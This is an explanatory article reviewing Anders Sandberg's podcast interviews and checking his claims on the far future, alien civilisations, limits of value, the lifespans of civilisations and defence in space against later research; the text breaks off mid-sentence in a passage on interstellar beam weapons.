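# Anders Sandberg's podcast interviews and the claims he made in them

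## Who Anders Sandberg is and which interviews he has given

Anders Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who studies the very long-term future, technologies that could change the human condition, and unlikely but enormous disasters. He worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, and now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He has given long podcast interviews since at least 2012. They matter more than most academics' interviews because the book behind many of his claims, *Grand Futures*, is unfinished, and his spoken explanations are the only public version of parts of it.

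He came to these subjects from computing and neuroscience. According to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg*, a summary of his career, he wrote a master's thesis at Stockholm University on gesture recognition and then, between 1997 and 2003, a doctoral thesis on neural network models of memory. The networks he studied settle into one of several stable patterns, so they can recall a whole memory from a fragment. In 2006 he moved to Oxford to work on ENHANCE, a European Union project on the ethics of using technology to improve human abilities. The faculty gives 2007 as the year he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, while the page for unNatural Selection's podcast episode *Intelligence Eats Reality* gives 2006. The dates probably differ because the institute shared ENHANCE with the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an arrangement Sandberg (2024)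 describes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005, and in its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides him. Human enhancement was the main subject at first. By about 2010 the group had come to think that catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence would matter more in the years ahead, and most of its work moved there, though Sandberg kept up his research on the ethics of altering the brain. The Future of Humanity Institute counts *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which he wrote with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, among its key papers, and it is a useful guide to reading the rest of him. It concerns arguments that give a disaster a tiny probability. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

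P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a billion if the argument is correct, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which is a thousand times the original figure. The same caution applies to calculations about moving galaxies.

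By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who wrote its final report, warned readers that his history would "not be unbiased, nor complete". His page at the Stockholm institute, *Anders Sandberg*, lists subjects including brain emulation, AI safety, and how risk models mislead people.

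Three terms from this research recur in the interviews. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors could recover. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as the people it serves would want.

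Sandberg is also openly a transhumanist, someone who thinks that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and disease. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Where are the aliens?*, that he and Bostrom already knew each other from transhumanist circles when Bostrom recruited him. In 2023 he brought up the label himself while answering the objection that nobody can live indefinitely, because anyone who lives long enough will change into a different person. Sandberg accepts that he would change in this way and is content with it, provided he would endorse every step. His transhumanism affects what he counts as a good outcome, so a reader who would see a posthuman descendant as a loss will value the futures he describes differently.

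### The main interviews

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, has recorded the fullest conversations with Sandberg. The list below is roughly in date order.

- May 2012. Danaylov (2012), in *Anders Sandberg*, talked with him for Singularity Weblog about his path from science fiction to ethics, human enhancement and threats to humanity.
- May 2018. Rob Wiblin split one conversation into episodes 29 and 33 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The first half is about why people see no aliens and how a civilisation could settle the universe. The second half, which Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, published three weeks later, covers ageing, long-lived dictators and nuclear war.
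- 2020 or later. On the podcast *Utilitarian* he discussed *Grand Futures*, including whether humanity should expand into space before it has solved ethics.
- December 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022) runs for about an hour. A companion episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future*, deals with how values change and whether the universe could contain infinite value.
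- April 2023. On Hear This Idea (2023), episode 62, the hosts Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti asked mainly about *Grand Futures* and its method.
- Before the Oxford institute closed. For the Existential Hope podcast of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, he talked about the benefits and risks of AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology.
- 6 October 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023), episode 165, again with Wiblin, lasts 2 hours 48 minutes.
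- August 2024. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024) Spencer Greenberg questioned him about energy, economic growth and the physics of computing.
- After April 2024. The unNatural Selection episode covers brain implants, cognitive enhancement, forecasting and existential risk.
- July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), which runs for more than an hour and a half, Gus Docker asked him to suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2030 and to work out what follows.

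He has continued to lecture. The Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg* includes a 2026 talk on how fast people could build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light.

Three of his best-known themes come from his October 2023 interview. He described the best futures he could imagine about 11 minutes in, turned to war in space after 27 minutes, and a little over an hour in discussed whether civilisations age.

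### *Grand Futures*

Sandberg decided to write the book in November 2016, during a hailstorm on a Dutch beach. A leadership school had invited him to speak at a meeting and then sent everyone to walk along the sea in silence and think about their "vision". He decided to bring together his research, which was scattered over many papers. He told 80,000 Hours that friends who saw the outline advised him to cut the first third, which was about how to solve all the world's problems. The remaining material covers the limits that physics sets for a civilisation that survives: how rich it could become, how far it could spread, how much energy it could gather and how much it could compute. He discusses what is worth doing only late in the book.

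A listener asked what use this is to anyone alive now. Sandberg answered that people need some reason to think the future is worth saving, and that mapping the limits shows which opportunities are running out. His examples are slow, such as the expansion of the universe putting other galaxy clusters beyond reach in a few hundred billion years. But he thinks other opportunities may be running out faster without anyone having noticed.

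By 2023 the draft had reached 1,400 pages, and Wiblin's text-to-speech software took 33 hours to read it at a fast pace. Many sections were only partly done. Chapters on familiar subjects, such as sustainability or space habitats, held Sandberg up because each had a large literature that he would have to review. When there are only two papers on a question, he can in effect write the third and move on. The most original chapters are therefore the easiest to write, but they are also the hardest for anyone else to check because so few people have worked on the same questions. He knew this, and said he could use a small army of fact-checkers and someone to manage them.

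One long chapter is about what would change if current physics is wrong. Sandberg thinks a small error in general relativity would hardly matter, since black holes would still behave much as he assumes, but an error in the Landauer limit would matter a great deal. The limit is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far below what present computers use. Sandberg explained on Clearer Thinking that he uses the limit to turn an estimate of a distant civilisation's energy supply into an estimate of how much it could compute.

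In 2023 he said he was getting tired of *Grand Futures* and took that as a good sign. He then turned to a second book, on law and AI with the jurist Cyril Holm, which grew to 600 pages. In July 2025 he told Docker that *Grand Futures* had been resting on his sofa and that he was now "rebooting" it, with newer references and more people to check the contents. When he had earlier asked a GPT model to finish a passage on breathable atmospheres, it produced figures he could not trust, and checking them took more time than the model saved. By 2025 he found such systems good at finding obscure literature. There was no sign of a published edition by December 2026, so only people he has shown the draft to can check the calculations he cites from it.

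### Exploratory engineering

The book uses exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits without predicting what anyone will build. For example, a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light would keep running into interstellar dust. Sandberg considers the best shield anyone could ever make out of atoms, rather than assuming that materials science will one day supply one that is hard enough. The strongest chemical bond joins carbon to oxygen in carbon monoxide, but the molecule can't be used as armour because it doesn't link up into anything larger. Diamond is close to the limit among solids. Above a certain speed, a dust grain brings in more energy than any chemical bonds can withstand.

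It takes about 60 million joules to break a kilogram of diamond into single atoms. A kilogram of dust hitting a probe at 11 kilometres per second has that much kinetic energy, and at a tenth of the speed of light it has more than seven million times as much. No material will escape damage, so a designer has to choose a lower speed, add shielding, or send many probes and expect to lose some.

Sandberg compared the impact of a grain to a small nuclear explosion. Taken literally, the comparison fits a one-gram pebble at nine tenths of the speed of light, which would release about as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT. A typical interstellar grain, a fraction of a micrometre across, would release roughly a joule. Sandberg acknowledged that most dust is too fine to damage a well-built probe, and said he worries about larger gravel, which astronomers can hardly observe.

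Such bounds hold only for the types of matter they cover. Sandberg mentioned stranger types, such as quark matter, but none of them looks stable without enormous pressure. The method is also much better at ruling things out than at showing that they will happen, because physics may allow a machine that nobody can build, pay for or keep running.

### How far to trust the transcripts

80,000 Hours edits its transcripts and labels the speakers, so its transcripts are the safest source for Sandberg's words, though a few errors remain. The 2023 transcript has "Lambda limit" where Sandberg must have meant the Landauer limit, and a heading about semiconductors above a discussion of superconductors.

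Software produced the transcript of the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*. It labels every turn "Speaker", so readers have to work out from context whether Docker or Sandberg is talking, and it has "zero-sub game" for "zero-sum game". The unNatural Selection transcript is also automatic and turns Sandberg's Mimir Center into the "Meer Center". A program has probably smoothed that transcript, because its sentences are tidy and finished, with none of the detours that fill his other interviews. It is good enough for the gist of his views, but not for quoting without checking the audio.

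Sandberg's claims can be mistaken even when the transcript is accurate. He talks from memory about many fields, and he admits to trespassing in disciplines where he has "no real business". Several of his hosts work for organisations that share his concern with existential risk, so he is seldom questioned by people who reject it altogether. Some of his claims have also been seriously challenged since he made them. In episode 29, in May 2018, he explained a theory he had already published with two colleagues, that aliens may be lying dormant until the universe cools and each unit of energy allows more computation. A year later Wiblin and Harris added a note to the episode's page saying that the theory had been strongly disputed in a new paper, on the ground that it rests on a misunderstanding of the physics of computing. For exact figures, his published papers are more reliable than his interviews.

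### A forecast that came due

Most of Sandberg's claims are about things too far off to test, but in 2023 he made a forecast that could be checked soon. That July a South Korean team had reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature, carrying current without resistance. Laboratories were still trying to reproduce the result when Wiblin asked Sandberg for his odds, which he put at 15%, slightly higher than the day before. He knew of no good theoretical reason why such a material couldn't exist, and the superconductors of the 1980s, which work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, had already shocked physicists. He also warned that the evidence could be misleading, since some materials levitate over a magnet without being superconductors.

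LK-99 is not a superconductor. By mid-August 2023 researchers had traced the sudden drop in its resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity whose structure changes at about 104°C. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the compound and found they were insulators. Ordinary magnetism accounted for the partial levitation.

Sandberg correctly judged the event unlikely, and his reasons were sensible. His 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0225. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. As Wiblin pointed out, many materials scientists were more sceptical at the time, and they would have scored better. One forecast cannot show whether the things Sandberg rates at 15% happen about 15% of the time, and it is very weak evidence about his judgement of the next billion years.

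## How good the future could be and how far life could spread

When Wiblin asked in 2023 which plausible futures would be amazing, Sandberg described three that differ enormously in how much of the universe people would use. In the largest, humanity brings existential risk under control and turns half the Earth into a wilderness reserve. Some people stay to look after the planet, while others settle the solar system, then other stars, then other galaxies. After the stars burn out, their descendants live on energy from black holes, perhaps until protons decay, which Sandberg puts more than 10³⁶ years away.

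In the smallest future Sandberg describes, people copy the workings of their brains into computers and live as software. He once calculated that solar panels over part of the Sahara could run all of humanity this way indefinitely, given a very energy-efficient kind of computer that so far exists only in laboratories. He expects those who stay biological to see the change as a sort of suicide. He also doubts that this way of life would last, because sooner or later someone would want to see the material world their grandfather used to talk about.

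Sandberg's point about his third future is that he can't describe it. Early life on Earth felt nothing. Later some animals could feel pleasure and pain, and much later a few acquired a sense of justice. He asks why the series should stop with humans, who may be like slime that thinks photosynthesis is the highest good. His argument extrapolates from very few steps, and humans chose which steps to count, so it can't be used to predict what the next value might be. It works better as a reason not to lock in the values people have now.

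### An open future with room for villages

Sandberg wants an open future, in which many different ways of living remain possible. Extinction would permanently rule that out. He also worries about futures that look perfect but require everyone to live alike, and about a single world authority that prevents catastrophes but sacrifices people's autonomy. He thinks that sacrifice might be worth making, but only after careful thought. He told Laurenson, in *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, that he wants a future like a coral reef, where posthuman offshoots of every size compete and depend on each other.

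Sandberg says many people want to live in a Cotswold village, with cricket, tea with the vicar and sensible neighbours, and have no wish to move galaxies. He thinks such "humble futures" are close to most people's idea of a good life. He would like both humble and ambitious futures, because nobody knows which is right. If some people live in villages while others build Dyson spheres, humanity has a better chance of getting it right somewhere. The two groups would need agreements, for instance to keep megastructures out of the villagers' night sky.

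His evidence that this can work is the Amish, who maintain a deliberately humble society inside the United States, protected by its laws. This is a real but favourable case, because the Amish have a tolerant host and courts that can restrain it. It is hard to say what would restrain a civilisation that commands whole stars. Keeping a community's future open can also narrow its children's options. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, which helps the community survive but makes it harder to leave.

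Sandberg pointed out that expansion could also multiply suffering. If people covered millions of planets with jungle, vast numbers of animals would starve, fall ill or get eaten. Anyone who gives suffering priority therefore has reason to oppose expansion altogether. Sandberg countered that spreading out makes extinction less likely, so even a strict rule against risking astronomical suffering might permit just enough expansion to keep humanity safe. Beyond that, he again recommended hedging by trying many kinds of future, because people are so unsure about ethics.

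The hedge won't satisfy this critic, because a village in the Cotswolds doesn't help the animals on other planets. Waiting also leaves a civilisation free to expand later, whereas nobody can call back probes that copy themselves. Waiting loses little by Sandberg's own account, since other galaxy clusters go out of reach so slowly. He even told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that waiting for faster probes can be worthwhile. His case for openness therefore seems to support settling more of the ethics before launching anything.

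### Reaching other galaxies, and powering what gets there

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that humanity could probably begin to colonise other galaxies in the foreseeable future if it wanted to. As Sandberg explained the plan in 2018, machines would take Mercury apart over a few decades and turn it into solar collectors. Six hours of sunlight would then power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would land on an asteroid, build factories from it and send copies to the other stars in its galaxy, so two generations of probes would be enough. Probes travelling at 90% of the speed of light could reach billions of galaxies. Crossing the space between galaxies is easier than crossing a galaxy because it contains so little dust.

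Sandberg's favourite power source for the far future is a black hole. Matter dropped near one forms a spinning disc. Friction heats the disc, and a very large Dyson sphere could collect the heat it radiates. The matter sinks inward as it loses energy, until it reaches the last stable orbit and falls in with its remaining energy. That orbit is closer in around a fast-spinning black hole, so the matter releases more energy before falling in.

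Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that matter falling into a rapidly spinning black hole could release almost 40% of its mass as energy. General relativity gives 5.7% for a black hole that doesn't spin and 1 − 1/√3, about 42%, for one spinning as fast as possible. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7%. At 40%, one kilogram yields 3.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, so about 17 tonnes of any matter would supply roughly what the world now uses in a year. A real plant would get less, since it could not capture all the energy and its black hole might spin more slowly.

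Moving a star needs much more patience. Sandberg uses a device called a Shkadov engine:

1. Place a half-shell of thin aluminium reflectors on one side of the star. Starlight pushes them outward and gravity pulls them back, so with careful steering they stay in place.
2. The reflectors send light back, so more of it leaves on the open side. The star slowly recoils towards the reflectors and takes them along.
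3. Over a few million years, steer the star past another one. Gravity can then change its speed by tens of kilometres per second.
4. Do the same with other stars, and keep correcting the errors.

Nearly all the acceleration comes from the encounters. If all the Sun's light left in one direction, the push would equal the Sun's power divided by the speed of light, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ newtons. Over a million years, that would increase the Sun's speed by only about 20 metres per second.

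In Centauri Dreams' *Cosmic Engineering and the Movement of Stars* (2018), the astronomer Avi Loeb explained that this is so inefficient because light carries very little momentum for its energy. An engine that used the same energy to move a heavy object at speed *v* would give it 2*c*/*v* times as much momentum, where *c* is the speed of light, or 30,000 times as much at 20 kilometres per second. Sandberg knows that foil is a poor engine but uses it because he can calculate what it does without assuming any impressive technology.

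He estimates that a civilisation could rearrange the galaxy in a few hundred million years. If the Milky Way and Andromeda merge, it could store the energy of the collision by pairing up their stars. It could also stop the Milky Way from flinging out its stars, which would otherwise happen over about 10²⁰ years. It is unclear whether any society could keep such a project going for long enough.

### Whether value has an upper limit

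If matter and energy are finite, the good that anyone can do with them may be finite too. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) began with economic growth in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* An economy that grows by 1% a year for 10,000 years becomes about 10⁴³ times as large. They estimated the mass of the Milky Way at 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, including dark matter, so each kilogram would have to produce several times as much as the whole world does today. Most of the galaxy would also be too far away to reach in that time.

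Their example is 2% growth for 100,000 years, which multiplies the economy by 10⁸⁶⁰. Even if every 70 kilograms of the galaxy became a person who produced as much as today's world economy, the average return over 100,000 years would be only about 0.1% a year. Growth can't stay exponential in the long run, because the volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

But value doesn't have to grow with mass. The *Mona Lisa* would be worth less if someone replaced its atoms with others of the same kind, so most of its value is in people's minds. Perhaps people could value the same world more and more forever. Sandberg and Manheim reply that valuing needs information, because preferring one thing to another requires telling them apart and ranking them. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who worked out a limit on information in the early 1980s, told Plus Magazine that stored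 information always needs something physical to hold it. Finite matter can store only finite information, so a brain can represent only a limited number of levels of value. Two paintings that both reached the top level would seem equally good.

We can reach only a finite amount of matter because the universe's expansion is accelerating. We can never reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light years away, so only about 3% of the volume of the observable universe is within reach. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way could hold at most 10¹³⁴ bits according to one bound and about 10¹⁰⁶ according to another. Their argument works with either figure because it requires only that some limit exists.

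Some people think a human life is worth more than any amount of money. In a finite universe, this view doesn't require giving a life infinite value. Suppose that A always outranks B, that B always outranks C, and that at most M of each can exist. If each C scores one point, each B scores M + 1 and each A scores (M + 1)², no possible combination of Bs and Cs can outweigh a single A. Sandberg and Manheim print M² + 1 as the score for A, which can be too low because M Bs would score M² + M. The correction doesn't affect their conclusion.

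A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good whatever anyone believes, can object that value needs no mind to represent it. An animal's pleasure might be good even if nobody compared it with anything else. Sandberg and Manheim answer that people still have to compare their options when they choose, and that comparing takes computation. This argument limits only the value that can guide a decision, and Sandberg admitted in 2023 that readers who wanted a metaphysical limit might feel "almost cheated". A simpler reply is that finite matter has a finite number of possible arrangements, so if each has a finite value, one is the best, whether or not anyone knows it. To avoid this limit, the realist would have to claim that a single arrangement could be infinitely good.

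The argument also depends on current physics. A commenter on *The upper limit of value*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, put the chance that physicists are wrong about finiteness above 0.1%, and thought that too large to ignore. Even a tiny chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite, which would swamp every other consideration. Sandberg and Manheim grant that they can't rule out infinite value, but they question whether anyone has to follow expected value in a single, unrepeatable gamble on the laws of physics.

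Technological progress could have a limit that no one ever reaches. Toby Ord and the late computer scientist Peter Eckersley once bet on whether progress would be over by the time humanity met aliens. Ord thought it would, and Sandberg sees evidence for both sides. In favour of Ord's view, well-defined problems have best answers. For example, signals in glass fibre already travel at about two thirds of the speed of light (Sandberg said a third), so no new design could make them twice as fast.

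Other problems have no single best answer, because people want different things. Sandberg worked out a cooling system for an efficient Dyson sphere and found it needed 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen, far more than all the planets contain. Engineers would have to trade efficiency against material, and they could argue about the right balance for a very long time. Each extra bit of information in a design also doubles the number of possible designs. A fixed amount of matter can't go on improving for ever, as Ord says, but Eckersley may be right that nobody will ever finish looking for the best arrangement.

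### Why nobody has seen any aliens

If humans could spread between galaxies, other civilisations could too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached Earth by now. This sharpens the Fermi paradox, because with so many places for life to start, people expect to see signs of aliens but see none.

One explanation for why we see no aliens, which Sandberg discussed in his 2018 interview, is that they are dormant. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic call this aestivation, or sleeping through the summer, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Waiting would let the aliens compute more with the same energy, because the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, is proportional to temperature. Space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in something over a trillion years it will approach a minimum of around 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. A joule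 would then allow about 10³⁰ times as much computation. The aliens would have to guard their resources in the meantime, since one planet saved until then would be worth as much as the whole observable universe is now. Sandberg gave this explanation a 10% chance of being right, and admitted he might be fond of it because it was his.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published their objection in 2019. A computer that erases a bit has to get rid of entropy, which is roughly disorder. The energy this takes depends on the temperature of space only if the computer sends the entropy into space. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its maximum disorder, and this matter can absorb one bit of entropy for each bit erased, at any time. Waiting for space to cool doesn't increase the supply of such matter, so the aliens have no reason to sleep.

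Sandberg had mentioned this loophole in the 2018 interview, saying that someone could erase information by scrambling a planet full of particles whose spins all pointed the same way. He thought it made little difference to the overall picture, but the objection shows that it matters a great deal. Without the factor of 10³⁰, his 10% looks much too high.

A simpler answer is that there may be nobody there. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as how many stars form each year, how often life starts on a suitable planet and how long civilisations last. They usually enter one best guess for each. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show why this is misleading. Suppose nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking 0.1 for all of them gives each star a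 one in a billion chance of a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, 21% of the resulting galaxies are empty, because a few low values multiplied together are enough to make civilisations very rare.

They first picked values for the real factors at random from estimates in the literature, and found a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. With their own ranges, the chances were 52% and 38%. The mean number of civilisations per galaxy was still 27 million, because a few very optimistic draws pull it up, but the median was 0.32. They then took into account that nobody has found any aliens. A search of 1,000 stars that found nothing would raise the chances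 only to 53% and 39%. If it is really true that nobody has settled this part of the galaxy, the chances rise to 99.6% and 85%.

The estimate's weak point is the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let it vary over about 200 powers of ten, partly because a random search for the right large molecules could take extremely long. Calculations like that can mislead. A protein that folded by random search would need far longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. If chemistry before life had its own shortcuts, the range is too wide and the estimated chance of being alone is too high. Nobody yet knows of a shortcut that would settle the matter, so a very wide range seems fair. But the 38% reflects how little people know, and Sandberg accepts that evidence about how easily life starts would count for much more.

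The calculation also affects how worried people should be about their own future. Hanson's "great filter" is whatever step between dead matter and a visible civilisation is so unlikely that we see no other civilisations. If the filter lies ahead, humanity will probably not get through it. But seeing no one else should change the least certain estimates most, which are those for how life began. In the paper, the median estimate for life starting on a planet falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate for how long civilisations last falls by a factor of two at most. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore only weak evidence that humanity will die out, unless scientists can narrow the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten.

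By 2023 Sandberg had become fond of Hanson's "grabby aliens" model. He said a chapter of *Grand Futures* had contained all the pieces of it, but he hadn't put them together. In the model, some civilisations expand and stop new intelligent species from arising wherever they settle, so a young species can appear only in space that nobody has taken yet. Quiet aliens are hard to see, and expanding ones haven't arrived, though humans might start to notice them in a billion years or so. The model also explains why humans appeared so early. Stars will shine for 10 to 100 trillion years, and humans appeared within the first 14 billion. If other civilisations will soon fill all the space, new species can't appear much later.

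Sandberg conceded a big difficulty with Hanson's model. If these civilisations fill the universe, almost everyone who ever lives should belong to one of them, so it is strange to find oneself living before they arrive. He suggested that each might merge into a single vast mind, which would count as one observer against a trillion ordinary humans, but he wasn't convinced. He then said that arguments from one's own existence may not be reliable. That doubt also weakens the model, because its explanation of why humans are early is an argument of the same kind. Without that explanation, the main evidence for the model is the empty sky, which fits just as well with humanity being alone. If humanity is alone, life from Earth could spread to every galaxy it can reach, but in Hanson's model it would run into neighbours and have to share.

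## Whether civilisations age and whether they would fight in space

While working out how to move stars, Sandberg realised that society might limit such projects more than physics does. Rearranging a galaxy would take vastly longer than any human organisation has lasted, and if civilisations grow decadent and fall as they age, none could finish the job. He read historians' explanations of why civilisations rise and fall and found them compelling but contradictory. So he gathered data on how long past societies had lasted and looked for the curve that fitted best.

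### Collapse as bad luck

The best fit for civilisations, he told 80,000 Hours, was exponential decay. This means a constant hazard: the chance of collapse in the next year is the same however old a civilisation is. If T is the average lifespan, the chance of lasting at least t years is

S(t) = exp(−t/T).

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 300 years. A civilisation then has about a 4% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and one that has already lasted that long has the same chance of lasting another 1,000. Decadence or a growing environmental debt would make old civilisations more likely to fail than young ones. Sandberg saw no sign of this and concluded that civilisations probably fall through bad luck.

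He published the work in 2023 as a chapter, *The Lifespan of Civilizations*, in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. He found much the same pattern in European kingdoms and other states. Companies also face a fairly constant risk of failing, except that new ones are fragile and a few very old ones, such as Japanese inns at hot springs, are unusually safe. He attributes the pattern to societies repairing themselves. Oxford's rulebook, for example, is 10 centimetres thick, but after 800 years it would be much thicker if nobody had ever removed a rule. Cities seem even better at renewing themselves, and people still live in Jericho, which began not long after the Ice Age.

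In 2011, Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires, which averaged 220 years, followed an exponential pattern. Sivadas writes in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Sandberg's draft book extends this result to other sets of civilisations. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) covers 168 empires from the past 5,000 years. They lasted 298 years on average, and their median lifespan was 210 years, very close to the median of 207 expected from an exponential curve with that average.

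Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found that 87 civilisations that existed between 3000 BC and AD 1000 had a constant 0.35% risk of ending each year. This apparent confirmation deserves little weight, because Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports that risk rose with age among civilisations of the same period.

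### Why another study found ageing

Six weeks after Sandberg's interview came out, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reported in *The vulnerability of aging states* that premodern states do become more fragile with age. Luke Kemp, a co-author, described their data in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). They compiled Moros, a database of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and also used 291 states from Seshat, a large databank of historical societies. In both, the risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries or so and then levelled off.

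A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles roughly every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and keeps rising into old age. The states in Scheffer's study behave just as Sandberg would expect after their second century, so the findings conflict with his view only for younger states.

If states faced the same risk of collapse at every age, many would die young, but the databases contain few that did. Even Arbesman's data, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, have this gap. Fourteen of his 41 empires lasted less than a century, close to the 15 that the exponential curve predicts, but only two lasted 50 years or less, compared with a predicted eight. Either young states are unusually tough, or historians miss many of those that fail quickly.

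Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, tested the second explanation. He assumed that every state faces a constant risk, but that a state is more likely to enter the record the longer it lasts. The number of recorded states with lifespan t is then proportional to

exp(−at) × [1 − exp(−bt)],

where a is the yearly risk of collapse and b sets how quickly a state becomes noticeable. This fits the Moros data almost exactly as well as Scheffer's rising risk does, and the Seshat data slightly less well.

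Such gaps are likely because Seshat's compilers mostly sampled history once a century and could miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates. Historians may also treat a short-lived regime, such as the 11-year Commonwealth of England, as an upheaval within an older state. Sandberg had suspected something similar, since nobody thinks of a society that crashed immediately as a civilisation.

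The studies also disagree about what counts as an ending. Arbesman's table gives Rome 400 years and Byzantium 350, while Ciliberti treats them as a single empire that lasted over a thousand years. In Kemp's (2024) *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, a state can end when its form of government changes, as when Rome went from republic to empire. Kemp left out Elam and Venice because their statehood or dates were too uncertain, though they are among the five longest-lived empires on Ciliberti's list. Leaving out long-lived states makes old age look more dangerous than it was. Changes of dynasty don't explain the disagreement, because the ageing pattern remained when Scheffer and colleagues excluded dynasties.

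The risk curve across all civilisations could be flat even if each one is ageing. If fragile civilisations fall early, the survivors are sturdier than average, which lowers the measured risk at later ages.

Kemp also offers evidence for ageing that doesn't depend on a list of states. The first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest both collapsed repeatedly. Shortly before those collapses, their populations took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts, as one would expect of societies losing resilience. But these are only two cases, and neither group had states.

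Sandberg's claim therefore looks fairly safe for states more than two centuries old. For younger ones, the records don't yet show whether their apparent toughness is real or due to missing data. This matters for judging whether a present-day country is becoming more fragile, but it hardly affects his galactic projects. At a steady risk of 1 in 300 a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in a million billion, and a safer first two centuries would not change that chance much.

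### What backup civilisations could do

Bad luck is hard to prevent, so Sandberg recommends having several civilisations. If one crashes, the others can learn from it and resettle its part of space. In the same illustration, where civilisations last 300 years on average, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of 100 independent civilisations will last 1,000 years.

Without resettlement, the last of the 100 would fall after about 1,560 years on average, and starting with 200 would add only about 210 years. Survival over millions of years requires each civilisation to found, on average, more than one successor before it falls. If Scheffer and colleagues are right about ageing, resettlement would work even better, because the successors would start young. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their finding that new states have "some benefit of youth".

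The civilisations also have to fail independently. Suppose some shared danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying all of them at once. Then the chance that any survive for 1,000 years can't exceed 37%, however many there are. Civilisations that trade, share software or copy each other's ideas would share many dangers. Greater isolation would protect them from these dangers but make it harder for them to help each other.

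### Distance as a defence

One civilisation could bring down another through war, but Sandberg isn't sure that advanced civilisations would have reasons to fight, though he can imagine some. For example, a society that cared only about reducing suffering might want to take resources from a neighbour it thought was causing pain. How often such a society would attack depends partly on whether it could win.

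Sandberg argues that space becomes defence-dominant once people have spread out far enough, meaning that defending is easier than attacking. A missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, and a mobile target could have moved by then. Earth orbit is much more dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast, and even debris can destroy a spacecraft. He thinks war may first become harder as people move outwards, then easier when they learn to travel quickly between stars, and then harder again across a whole galaxy. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate everyone so completely that neither weapons nor messages could get through.

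To test the idea, he worked out what a Dyson sphere could do as a weapon. Lasers all over its surface would fire in step, concentrating a star's whole output into one beam that could boil away planets many light years off. A beam with the Sun's power could deliver enough energy to pull the Earth apart in about a week. But at such distances, whoever aims the beam sees only where the target was years earlier, because its light takes that long to arrive.

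Take a spacecraft 10 light years away, again as an illustration. The attacker sees light that left it 10 years ago, and the beam needs another 10 years to get there, so the crew have 20 years to move. If they accelerate steadily at a millionth of Earth's gravity, they will travel

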